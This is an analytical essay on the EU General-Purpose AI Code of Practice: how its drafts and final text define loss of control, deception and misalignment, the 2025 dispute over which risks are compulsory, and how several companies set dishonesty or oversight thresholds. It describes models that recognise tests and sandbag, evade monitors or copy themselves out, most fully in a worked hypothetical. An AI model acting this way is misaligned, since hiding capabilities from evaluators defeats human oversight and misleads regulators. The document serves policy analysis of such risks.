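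The sample shows how a company might turn the Chairs' definition into a policy, though METR did not present it as an ideal framework or have it reviewed for legal compliance. METR's justification for the deception tier reintroduces intent by describing a model that can "intentionally conceal" its capabilities or goals. Deception of overseers was easier for METR to specify than harmful manipulation, for which it called its own tier vague and left the justification and scenarios blank.

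### Testing models that may hide their abilities

Measure II.4.6 required companies to ensure that all their evaluations "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluation". The December draft had only committed them to strive for methods that reduced strategic underperformance. The new wording is firmer, and the glossary's definition of deception extends it to a model that behaves better than usual during a test, because that too gives testers a false belief.

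The Chairs did not explain how to meet the requirement. Their suggested methods include further training, better prompts, tools, versions of the model without safeguards, and access to its internal workings. Most of these draw out abilities that a model has not shown. For instance, a model that kept failing a hacking exercise may solve it after further training on a few examples. This is good evidence against sandbagging, but little evidence of how often the model misreports its ordinary work. The Chairs also dropped their target for engineering hours, which they now considered unsuitable for many companies and insufficient in any case.

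Other measures helped more with honesty. Measure II.4.11 required companies to give evaluators access to the model's written reasoning where necessary, and enough time and support to inspect results closely. The Chairs suggested that 20 business days would usually be enough. Measure II.4.12 required a safety margin to allow for abilities that testers had failed to draw out. Under Measure II.4.14, companies had to keep monitoring a model after release and collect relevant information that outsiders could not see, such as hidden reasoning. Companies could use this information to check whether the model behaved the same way with customers as in the tests.

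The third draft also changed the security rules. Measure II.7.5 treats models as possible insider threats that might copy themselves outside the company or sabotage its work.

Measure II.4.4, which was meant to save companies unnecessary work, fit badly with these precautions. It allowed a company to stop testing for a risk once a simple but rigorous evaluation had conclusively ruled it out, for example by showing that the model lacked the necessary ability. But the company would first have to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and that may take more work than the simple evaluation was meant to save.

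Measure II.4.2 let companies reuse earlier risk analysis for a "safely derived" model, such as a cheaper version of one they had already assessed. The new version had to score no higher than the original on tests of general capability. If the original scored 70 and the new version 60, the lower score would count towards treating the new version as safe, even if it had underperformed on purpose. The company also had to have made no changes that could foreseeably alter relevant propensities, which guarded against this to some extent. But a company may not foresee that a change in training will teach a model to underperform. The Chairs knew that an overly broad exemption could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

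A company's Model Report to the AI Office also had to describe how the company had drawn out the model's abilities in each evaluation. The Chairs did not ask the company to report separately on how it had checked for deception or what it had found.

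## The dispute of spring 2025 over which risks must be assessed

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed four compulsory risks and, in Appendix 1.2, others "for potential consideration". These included risks to privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Large-scale discrimination had been one of the main risks in both earlier drafts.

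The second list was partly binding. Under Measure II.3.1, a company "shall" also select any other systemic risk that it can reasonably foresee its model posing, if the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the company judges both conditions itself, and neither applies to the four compulsory risks. The Chairs described the additional risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which made the rule sound weaker than it was.

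Hugging Face thought there was too little evidence to require providers to assess the risk of loss of control. Rights groups and the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained instead that the Chairs had demoted harms people were already suffering.

### The evidence for loss of control

Hugging Face published its response two days after the draft came out. It accepted the entry on cyber offence because developers could measure that risk and describe plausible ways it could cause harm. It objected to the other three. On weapons, it cited a study of biological risks that found no immediate danger from current models. On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that the most advanced models played a major role in online misinformation. It was harshest about loss of control, which it called "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

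Hugging Face argued that without an established scientific consensus on these risks, no company could show that it had done meaningful due diligence. As in its comments on the first draft, it thought this would hurt small, open developers most. It therefore proposed moving all three risks to Appendix 1.2, at least until a review two years later. Large developers could continue to study them in the meantime.

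In an FAQ published with the draft, the Chairs had cited studies to support their concern about loss of control. By then, experiments had shown that, in artificial test settings, some models would mislead their developers or try to avoid oversight. Hugging Face considered the cited work "of marginal value at best" because most of it came from companies whose success depends on how capable their models seem, and because outsiders knew too little about the models tested, especially their training data.

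The point about commercial interest is weaker than it looks. A company may benefit if people think its model is clever enough to scheme, but the same belief gives customers a reason to leave and regulators a reason to investigate. The point about training data is stronger. A model trained on thousands of stories about computers refusing to shut down may be imitating them, and outsiders can't check this without the data. But imitation would only explain the behaviour, since a monitoring tool that a model disables in imitation of a novel is still disabled.

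The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 was probably the best summary of expert opinion at the time. Nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advised on it, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. It repeated the interim report's finding that existing models were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

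Hugging Face could have cited the first finding and the Chairs the second. "Science fiction" is a poor description of a risk that experts disagree about this much, although their disagreement also shows how little anyone could prove. The report was also not fully independent support for the Chairs, because Bengio led both the report and one of the Code's working groups, though the report's rules required it to acknowledge disagreement among experts.

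Hugging Face's argument about due diligence relies on a stricter standard than the draft set. The Chairs required "state-of-the-art" methods, which their glossary defined as the most up-to-date ones recognised by industry consensus or AI Office guidance. They also allowed qualitative estimates where numbers were not enough. A company could therefore meet the requirement by running the best tests available and explaining their limits. Those tests might still reveal little about the risk, and Hugging Face was right to worry about that.

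The draft required test results of the quality that a major machine-learning conference would accept, but small companies, with fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets, could agree on an alternative with the AI Office. The Chairs wrote in their FAQ that they expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that put the number of models covered at around 25. The institute added that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a company spends on computing power to train such a model.

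Hugging Face doubted the estimate of 5 to 15 companies because small teams were increasingly using other people's open models to build state-of-the-art systems. The Chairs acknowledged part of this problem in a July 2025 statement on the *Code of Practice* (2025) website, which Vice-Chair Alexander Zacherl runs. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the duties limited to the most advanced models.

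Hugging Face's proposal would have had a large effect on the entries about deception. Loss of control, manipulation and weapons would no longer have been compulsory risks, which would have left only cyber offence. A company that regarded loss of control as science fiction would presumably have concluded that it was not reasonably foreseeable and never selected it. Deception and misalignment would have stayed on the list of sources, but companies use that list to build scenarios for the risks they have selected, and a model misreporting its own software tests has no obvious place in a cyber offence scenario. Companies would still have had to guard against deception while testing for cyber offence.

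Later work has not settled the argument. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that by November 2025, a California law and a bill in the US Senate also addressed loss of control. This shows that legislators took the risk seriously, but not that it is likely. *All Governances Papers*, a page on Apollo Research's policy work, adds that some leading developers address the risk in their own safety policies, though the term "loss of control" still has no agreed meaning.

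*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Its inclusion suggests that researchers take the risk seriously and that the methods for assessing it still need work. This supports Hugging Face's complaint about testing but weakens its claim that the risk is implausible.

### Discrimination and other rights on the optional list

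CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) made the most detailed case for fundamental rights. CDT argued that the compulsory list should include fundamental-rights risks, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. It also objected to the condition that any additional risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, which it thought would encourage companies to avoid looking at rights at all.

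CDT explained that a place on the compulsory list mattered because a company had to set a tier at which each compulsory risk became unacceptable. It added that external assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified, so if the company overlooked discrimination, they had no duty to point this out. CDT did not ask the Chairs to remove loss of control from the list, although CDT Europe had called that entry broad and vague in its comments on the first draft.

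5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, made a similar demand. Its signatories, including CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, wanted the main list to cover fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They noted that the *International AI Safety Report* had described several of these harms as "already well established".

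The letter also responded to an explainer the Chairs published with the draft. According to the letter, the Chairs wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by adopting a framework that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the company policies cited in the explainer seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Policies from Meta and Google, among others, left out bias and discrimination. This is a strong objection, because a Code that takes its list of risks from companies' existing policies will leave out the same risks they do.

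The Ada Lovelace Institute was milder in its own statement. It said that the Chairs had narrowed the range of risks and considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft, but still called the third draft "significant progress". It welcomed the planned regular updates and wanted later versions to be much more ambitious. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, named the taxonomy as one of its two main concerns, along with transparency, in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). It accepted that the Chairs could no longer change much, but argued that the Act gave them ample room to protect consumers better. CAIDP warned that the draft had moved further from the spirit of the Act.

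On 25 March, politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led them for the Spanish presidency of the Council. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not require companies to assess and mitigate risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

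The negotiators said the draft made assessing these risks "entirely voluntary". That overstates the change, given the rule in Measure II.3.1, but they had also noticed the rule's conditions. One of them, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, complained of a "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria", as reported in Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025).

The first replies to the letter made no commitments. Schaake noted its strong wording on the scope of the law and said the drafters looked forward to further discussion, according to Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The Commission reserved its position until it had seen the final draft. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and came away hopeful. He also told Meyer he thought pressure was coming from the United States, where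 the Trump administration opposed European regulation of technology companies.

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, withdrew from the drafting process on 2 April (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). The organisation complained that industry had too much influence and that the Code contained no concrete measure to protect access to reliable information. False content was another of the risks in Appendix 1.2.

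### Whether other laws cover those harms

The Chairs did not deny that these harms were serious. In a note on the changes to the taxonomy, they wrote that some of the risks they had moved were "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or through other EU laws, naming the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT found gaps in each of these laws.

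| Law | Gap identified by CDT |
|---|---|
| AI Act's rules on AI systems | Many products built on a model fall outside the strict rules, and the rules that do apply often cannot reach a fault in the model itself |
| GDPR | Whether it applies to a model can depend on a case-by-case judgement of whether the model is anonymous |
| Digital Services Act | Only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to rights |
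| Digital Markets Act | It covers companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to rights |

A firm might build a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's model. The AI Act treats such tools as high-risk, so the firm must manage risks to fundamental rights. But it only has to address risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its tool or by giving users adequate technical information. If the model itself ranks women lower, the firm can't retrain it. The firm could switch to another model, but it might not know that it should, because the draft did not require the model's provider to tell it about any checks for bias in the training data.

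CDT's case is weaker on the GDPR, because that law already exists and regulators and courts can over time reduce the uncertainty about how it applies to a model. CDT still had a point that the Code could have set out what companies should do in the meantime.

The signatories of the joint letter objected to the Chairs' reasoning more generally, arguing that the Act requires providers to deal with all systemic risks, whatever duties other laws place on other companies. Article 55 supports them, since it contains no exception for risks that another law covers. The Chairs had also applied their reasoning inconsistently. Hacking and biological weapons are illegal under many other laws, yet the Chairs rightly kept both on the compulsory list. Punishing a criminal afterwards does not replace checking beforehand what a model can help someone do, and this is also true of discrimination.

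An unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, used the Chairs' reasoning to ask them to move harmful manipulation off the compulsory list. One reason it gave was that Article 5 of the Act already bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also argued that manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model and is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

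The paper did not challenge the inclusion of loss of control among the risks companies must assess, although that risk also depends partly on the product built around a model. Under its proposal, companies would still have had to examine whether a model deceives the people overseeing it, but deception of the public would no longer have been on the compulsory list.

The existence of other laws is a less convincing reason to leave loss of control out of the required assessment. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk products, but a model can mislead its developers before anyone has built a product with it.

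### What the legal definition requires

Two phrases in Article 3(65) matter most here. Loss of control more easily fits "specific to the high-impact capabilities", while discrimination more easily fits "actual or reasonably foreseeable".

Loss of control depends on advanced capabilities, since people can easily switch off a weak model. It is harder to say whether its effects were reasonably foreseeable in March 2025. No one claimed they were "actual", and some experts thought the scenario implausible. But an event can be foreseeable without being probable. Engineers can foresee the failure of a dam that will probably stand for a century, because they can describe how it would fail.

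The Chairs could describe some of the steps towards loss of control, such as a model hiding a fault from its testers and then receiving wide permissions, but they had less evidence that those steps would lead to large-scale harm. Their legal case therefore relied a good deal on Recital 110, in which the legislators had named "unintended issues of control". Hugging Face did not address that recital in its response. The Chairs could also have relied on the precautionary recital of their second draft, although extrapolating from current research makes a future risk foreseeable only if the trend is reasonably clear.

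Discrimination, by contrast, has actual effects, and Recital 110 names it too, but it is hard to call it "specific" to high-impact capabilities because weak models also discriminate. In their July statement, the Chairs called this condition the "core component" of the definition. Their reading fits the wording of Article 3(65) well and explains their reluctance to include every harm that a popular model might cause.

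The negotiators thought the Chairs had confused two questions. They argued that high-impact capabilities help decide which models fall under the rules, but that the provider of any such model must assess all the serious risks it poses. Article 51 partly supports them, because it also lets the Commission designate a model for its impact. If the Commission designated a fairly ordinary model because 200 million Europeans use it, a strict reading of "specific" might leave the provider with almost nothing to assess, which would make the designation pointless. But Article 3(65) weakens the negotiators' argument, because it requires the risk, and not just the model, to be specific to those capabilities. They left that phrase out when they quoted the definition.

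CDT cited research suggesting that larger models can become more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even as they get better at understanding the dialect. If so, some discrimination grows with capability. One study of one dialect doesn't establish that discrimination in general does, but it is a good reason not to exclude the whole subject, even on the Chairs' reading.

In its December 2024 answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission had also given both unintended issues of control and large-scale harmful discrimination as examples of systemic risk. The Chairs could probably have kept loss of control and added a narrower entry on discrimination, covering cases that get worse as models become more capable or as more businesses rely on the same few models. That would have addressed much of the rights groups' complaint without ignoring the word "specific".

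Benifei had been optimistic early on, but by late April he was still dissatisfied with the third draft and wanted the Commission to revise it substantially, according to *Brando Benifei believes that the Commission is not respecting the legislator’s wishes* (Szczepanski, 2025). The Chairs then missed the Act's deadline of 2 May.

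## The final Code of July 2025

The European Commission published the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the legal deadline, as three separately authored chapters. In the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on systemic risk, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues cut the March draft's 16 commitments on systemic risk to ten and again rewrote the entries on loss of control, misalignment and manipulation. They had explained many of their earlier changes in notes to the drafts, but the final chapter has no such notes, so readers mostly have to infer the reasons for the last changes.

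### The final entries

The Code now defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The "or" means that losing any one of these abilities is enough. Developers who can still shut a model down but can no longer change its behavior by retraining it have lost control in this sense.

The Chairs dropped the word "oversee", but "reliably" covers much of what it meant. An engineer who has a working off switch but a falsified log can't reliably direct the model, because she doesn't know whether it followed her last instruction.

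The final Code also dropped the word "autonomous" and the reference to large-scale threats. Read literally, the new wording is very broad, because nobody can direct any current model with complete reliability. Under a recital, however, companies should interpret doubtful cases in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a chatbot that ignores a request for shorter answers does not count as a loss of control. The entry still does not specify which humans must lose control, so a software agent that a customer can no longer control remains a borderline case.

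According to the entry, the risk "may emerge from" misalignment, deception, power-seeking and several other sources. This description now includes power-seeking but no longer includes evading human oversight, which is still on the list of capabilities. In March, the Chairs had introduced a similar list with "This includes", which sets a minimum under their glossary, whereas "may emerge from" sets none. The earlier drafts mixed up the risk and its causes. The new wording separates them, but it also gives a company more room to argue that deception is not relevant to its model.

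The final Code splits misalignment into two propensities, misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values, which need different tests. Testers can check for the first by comparing what the model did with what someone asked it to do, but to check for the second they must first decide whose values count. The Chairs gave "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example, so companies at least have a legal text to start from.

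The Code still lists the tendency to deceive as an example of using capabilities "in harmful ways", so a company can still argue that a false report that hurt nobody doesn't count. A neighbouring entry may cover such a report, because the propensity to "hallucinate" now also includes producing misinformation and obscuring sources of information. If a model presents an invented figure as the result of a software test, it arguably obscures where the figure came from, whether or not the software works.

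The entry on harmful manipulation now lists deception as a means, alongside persuasion and personalised targeting. It covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. In March, the Chairs had relied on the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices to explain "deceptive techniques". They now use the glossary term "deception", which has the same meaning in both risks. They also removed the rule that the risk exists unless a company can rule it out without reasonable doubt.

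This brings the two risks closer together. An executive who decides whether to release a powerful model is arguably a high-stakes decision-maker, so a model that misleads her about its abilities could fall under both entries. However, the manipulation entry covers risks from "enabling" such distortion, which suggests that the Chairs mainly had a human manipulator in mind.

The definition of deception barely changed. In the March draft it ended with behaviour that "undermines human oversight", and the final Code drops the word "human". This makes it easier to count a model that fools an automated monitor as deceptive.

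### What lasted and what the Chairs reversed

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the risk | Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Core of its definition | Inability to control "powerful autonomous" models | Inability to "oversee and control" powerful autonomous AI | Inability to "oversee and control" autonomous models | Humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
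| Deception in the risk's description | Not mentioned | An example | Part of a minimum list | A possible origin |
| Deception as a capability | "Persuasion, manipulation, and deception" | Not listed | "Capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" | Same as March |
| Deception as a propensity | "Tendency to deceive" | Tendency to "deceive" | An example of using capabilities in harmful ways | Same as March |
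| Misalignment | With human intent "and/or" values | With human intent "and" values | With human intent "or" values | Two entries, one for intent and one for values |
| Awareness of being tested | "Situational awareness", without explanation | Not mentioned under "self-reasoning" | Part of self-reasoning | Same as March |
| Deception defined? | No | No | Yes | Yes, with small edits |

Most of the reversals undo changes that the Chairs made in the second draft, which the European Commission published in December. The name "loss of human oversight", the quotation marks around "deceive" and the removal of deception from the capabilities all lasted less than three months. But two of the draft's changes survived. It explicitly linked deception to the risk of losing control, and it replaced "situational awareness" with "self-reasoning".

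The definition of deception was the most durable contribution of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final Code also kept that draft's merger of the tendency to deceive with other harmful uses of capabilities, so it has no separate propensity entry for deception like the one from November.

The Chairs also left out a reassurance, found in all three drafts, that many of the listed capabilities are useful. But they still call the entries only "potential" sources of risk.

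The rights groups got part of what they had asked for in the spring. Discrimination, privacy and democratic processes are still not among the four specified risks, but every Signatory must now compile a list of further risks, drawing on examples that include all three, and analyse which of them are systemic. The four specified risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation) do not go through this selection. The Chairs also kept their reading of the law that being specific to high-impact capabilities is an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. A Signatory can still use that condition to exclude discrimination, but it must describe its selection process to the AI Office.

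### A model that recognises a test

Suppose a company tests a new model before release on 100 tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself out of a secure network. The model solves 30. The engineers then put the same tasks in what looks like a customer's system, and it solves 70. In several transcripts of the original test, the model writes that it is probably being evaluated and then makes a mistake it makes nowhere else.

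Measure 2.1 requires the company to assess loss of control regardless of the model's score. The behaviour also matches the example in the glossary's definition of deception.

The company has more freedom under Measure 2.2, which requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk. It decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. A careful company would include one in which the model hides its ability to copy itself, passes its tests and then receives broad permissions inside the company, but a less careful one might write only about models that automate AI research. The March draft required companies to base the sources of risk in at least one scenario on the appendix, but the final text does not. Measure 2.1 refers to the appendix's list of sources only for risks outside the specified four. The AI Office could reply that the Chairs wrote the list for all of risk identification and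 that, under a recital, companies should interpret every measure by its purpose.

Under Commitment 3, which covers analysis, the company first gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as research on whether similar models recognise tests, and uses it to design its evaluations. The evaluations must be at least "state of the art". The March draft had tied that term to industry consensus or AI Office guidance, but the final glossary defines it as the forefront of the field, beyond what providers already accept. So the company can't defend an easily recognisable test by showing that competitors use it.

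Appendix 3.2 requires the company to minimise both under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out the model's full capabilities, and deception by the model, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Most of the suggested techniques, such as better tools and more computing time per task, mainly address under-elicitation. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can help with both.

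The appendix also sets two minimum standards for drawing out a model's abilities. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, which does little here because nobody is misusing it. They must also match customers' expected use of the model, including the same kinds of tools. The second standard is much more useful here because a test that resembles ordinary work is harder for the model to recognise. In the example, the engineers discovered the missing 40 tasks this way.

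Evaluations must also have internal validity, which means that their results are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting, according to the glossary. A company can choose how to demonstrate this. The Code's examples are rerunning tests under different conditions, inspecting transcripts closely, and using techniques to "measure and/or reduce the model's capability to evade oversight".

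Part of that capability is fairly simple to measure. The engineers could show the model 200 transcripts, half from tests and half from real work, and ask it to sort them. If it sorts 190 correctly, its low test scores deserve little trust. A result near 100, about what guessing would produce, would be more reassuring, although a model that sandbags on hacking tasks could also sandbag on this one.

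The results of reducing the capability are harder to interpret. The company could train a copy of the model to ignore signs that it is being tested. If the copy then solves 70 tasks instead of 30, that is good evidence that the original was holding back. But if the score stays at 30, the training may only have taught the copy to stop writing that it might be in a test. The company would also have to show that a result from the altered copy applies to the version it sells.

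These rules cover the full assessment before release. During development, Measure 1.2 allows "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not follow Appendix 3, although their results help the company decide whether to look more closely. A model that underperforms in those early checks could be used inside the company for months before anyone fully assesses it.

At the end of the analysis, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm. Measure 3.4 allows the estimate to be a number or a word such as "moderate".

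### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company must compare its results with risk tiers it sets itself. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities. They "may additionally" incorporate propensities, so the company doesn't have to include a tendency to sandbag. The company must use tiers for loss of control because it is one of the four specified risks. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

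Suppose the provider set a tier at 50 tasks out of 100. It must also add a safety margin to account for possible under-elicitation, and it chooses 15 tasks. This raises the original score of 30 to 45, which is still below the tier. The margin would have covered a modest testing error but not a model that hid more than half of its ability. The score from the disguised test puts the model well above the tier.

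Even then, the risk is not automatically unacceptable. The company writes its own Safety and Security Framework, which must describe what each tier means and which safeguards it requires. The company also chose the 100 tasks, the threshold of 50 and the margin of 15. But under Measure 4.2, it can't proceed if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable. It must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

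Measure 5.1 lets the company choose its safeguards, as long as they are appropriate and sufficiently robust. Here it could use some of the Chairs' examples, such as removing training data that might teach the model to write misleading accounts of its own reasoning, or building defences against the model's ability to subvert other safeguards. Another of their examples, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, wouldn't fix this problem. Appendix 4.4 adds protection against insider threats from models themselves, including isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

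A misleadingly low score can also weaken these protections. Commitment 6, on security, does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, and a model that hides its abilities might seem to qualify for this exemption. Low scores can also help a company classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which exempts it from testing by independent evaluators. The Chairs reduced the risk of a wrong "similarly safe or safer" classification by requiring a safety margin and by applying the ordinary testing rules to the benchmarks used for the comparison.

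### What the AI Office would see

The company describes all this in its Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires it to explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. In an honest report on this model, the company might state that its conclusions depend on the model being unable to tell the disguised test from real work.

Under Measure 7.3, the company must provide every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risk and explain how it drew out the model's abilities. Checks against deception still have no separate heading, but this explanation should cover them because Appendix 3.2 treats them as part of drawing out those abilities.

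The company must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the model reveals its suspicion in one transcript out of ten, five random samples will miss it about 59 per cent of the time. The Code also requires any particular transcripts that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk, so a company that has noticed transcripts that show this suspicion must submit them.

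The company must also describe the limits of its safeguards. The Chairs give the example of training on undesirable behaviour in a way that makes future instances harder to identify. The same concern applies to a model that has learned not to mention that it is being tested.

The AI Office doesn't approve the model in advance. It receives the report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it considers that the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim version. It may therefore not read the transcripts until three weeks after customers start using the model.

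The company might also not discover the underperformance until after release. Outside researchers might find it first, since under Measure 3.5 the company normally has to give an adequate number of them free access to the model, its written reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. If the discovery seriously undermines the original justification, the company has to update its report "within a reasonable amount of time". The company would probably have no serious incident to report, because a failed test would not yet have harmed anyone.

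### CSET's assessment and the Chairs' statement

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the chapter the same month and judged that it went far beyond current industry practice (CSET, 2025). CSET noted that companies must examine propensities as well as capabilities, but its example was hallucination, and it did not discuss deception or misalignment. Its review is therefore better evidence about the risk management process than about the taxonomy.

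The Code does not forbid a company from changing its risk criteria shortly before a release. The company in the example could raise its tier from 50 tasks to 80 and confirm the revised Framework two weeks before release. It couldn't do this secretly, because it would have to explain the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office. CSET recognised that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but it was too optimistic in thinking that having to set their criteria in advance would stop them from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release.

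CSET was more critical of the limited public transparency. Companies have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The public might therefore never learn that a model had underperformed in a test.

The Chairs and Vice-Chairs responsible for the chapter issued a statement on the day of publication. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They did not identify the trade-offs or mention deception, misalignment or loss of control. The statement is reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

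Most of it is addressed to the Commission. The Chairs wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who found the suspicious transcripts could use it if the company left them out of its report.

Their most urgent request was for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster recruitment for technical experts. They also proposed a unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI, because this was "nobody's job" at the time. The Code leaves so much to what a company considers "appropriate" that the AI Office needs people who can read a transcript, recognise a poorly disguised test and challenge the company's choice.

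## How the entries have been applied since August 2025

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full Signatories, including Anthropic. A few small firms were no longer on the list, such as Accexible, which the Commission still included in April 2026.

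Most of the 21 Signatories don't make models that fall under the rules on systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General-FAQ*, companies with no plans to build such a model can choose whether to sign the safety chapter. The entries on deception and loss of control therefore bind perhaps half a dozen Signatories in practice.

One of these is xAI, Elon Musk's company, which signed only the safety and security chapter. In announcing the decision, it said that "xAI supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). The company has accepted everything the Code contains on deception, misalignment and loss of control, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

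Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Act's duties still apply to any of these companies that places a sufficiently capable model on the EU market. But because Meta has not committed under the Code to assess loss of control, the AI Office would have to argue from the Act itself that Meta must assess this risk.

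### How four companies set their limits

The Code lets each company choose its own risk tiers, and the choices differ widely. The policies compared here are the public versions from 2025, around the time the duties began. Companies revise them often, and what they send to the AI Office may be more detailed than what they publish.

xAI has the only numerical limit on dishonesty. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allows the release of a model only if its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK is below one in two. MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it holds to be true. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for example by making it the press officer of a company with an embarrassing secret. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, that counts as a lie. This separates dishonesty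 from ignorance, since a model that is simply wrong gives the same wrong answer both times.

A limit of 50 per cent is very loose. xAI reported a rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4 and 49 per cent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so the newer model was more dishonest on this test and still passed. Every MASK question is designed to tempt the model to lie, so the figures don't mean that Grok lies in half of its ordinary conversations. They are also weak evidence of whether it would mislead its own developers, because lying as a press officer is closer to following a bad instruction than to evading oversight.

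xAI's limit is based on MASK, which measures a propensity, but the Code requires tiers defined by capabilities and treats propensities as an optional addition. The limit alone would therefore not meet the requirement for loss of control, even though it addresses deception more directly than any other company's threshold.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, has two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second if the company still can't rule this out when people or other software actively monitor the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

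Both levels describe capabilities. The reasoning is that a model unable to evade oversight can't do much harm even if it is inclined to, so the company doesn't first have to establish the model's propensities. This is a sensible place to start because propensities are hard to measure. The argument no longer holds once models become capable enough, and then someone has to show that the monitoring works or that the model won't try to evade it. Google DeepMind's announcement of this version also used language close to the Code's definition of loss of control, describing models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations.

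OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has no threshold for deception. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the closest of the three to loss of control. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One sign of the "Critical" level is that the company can make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

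The same document lists sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. OpenAI does measure deception, and in August 2025 it reported that GPT-5's reasoning model was deceptive in 2.1 per cent of responses in a sample representative of ChatGPT traffic, compared with 4.8 per cent for the earlier model o3. This figure is more useful than xAI's in one respect, because it reflects the kind of work people actually give the model. But the framework would not have stopped a release if the rate had risen.

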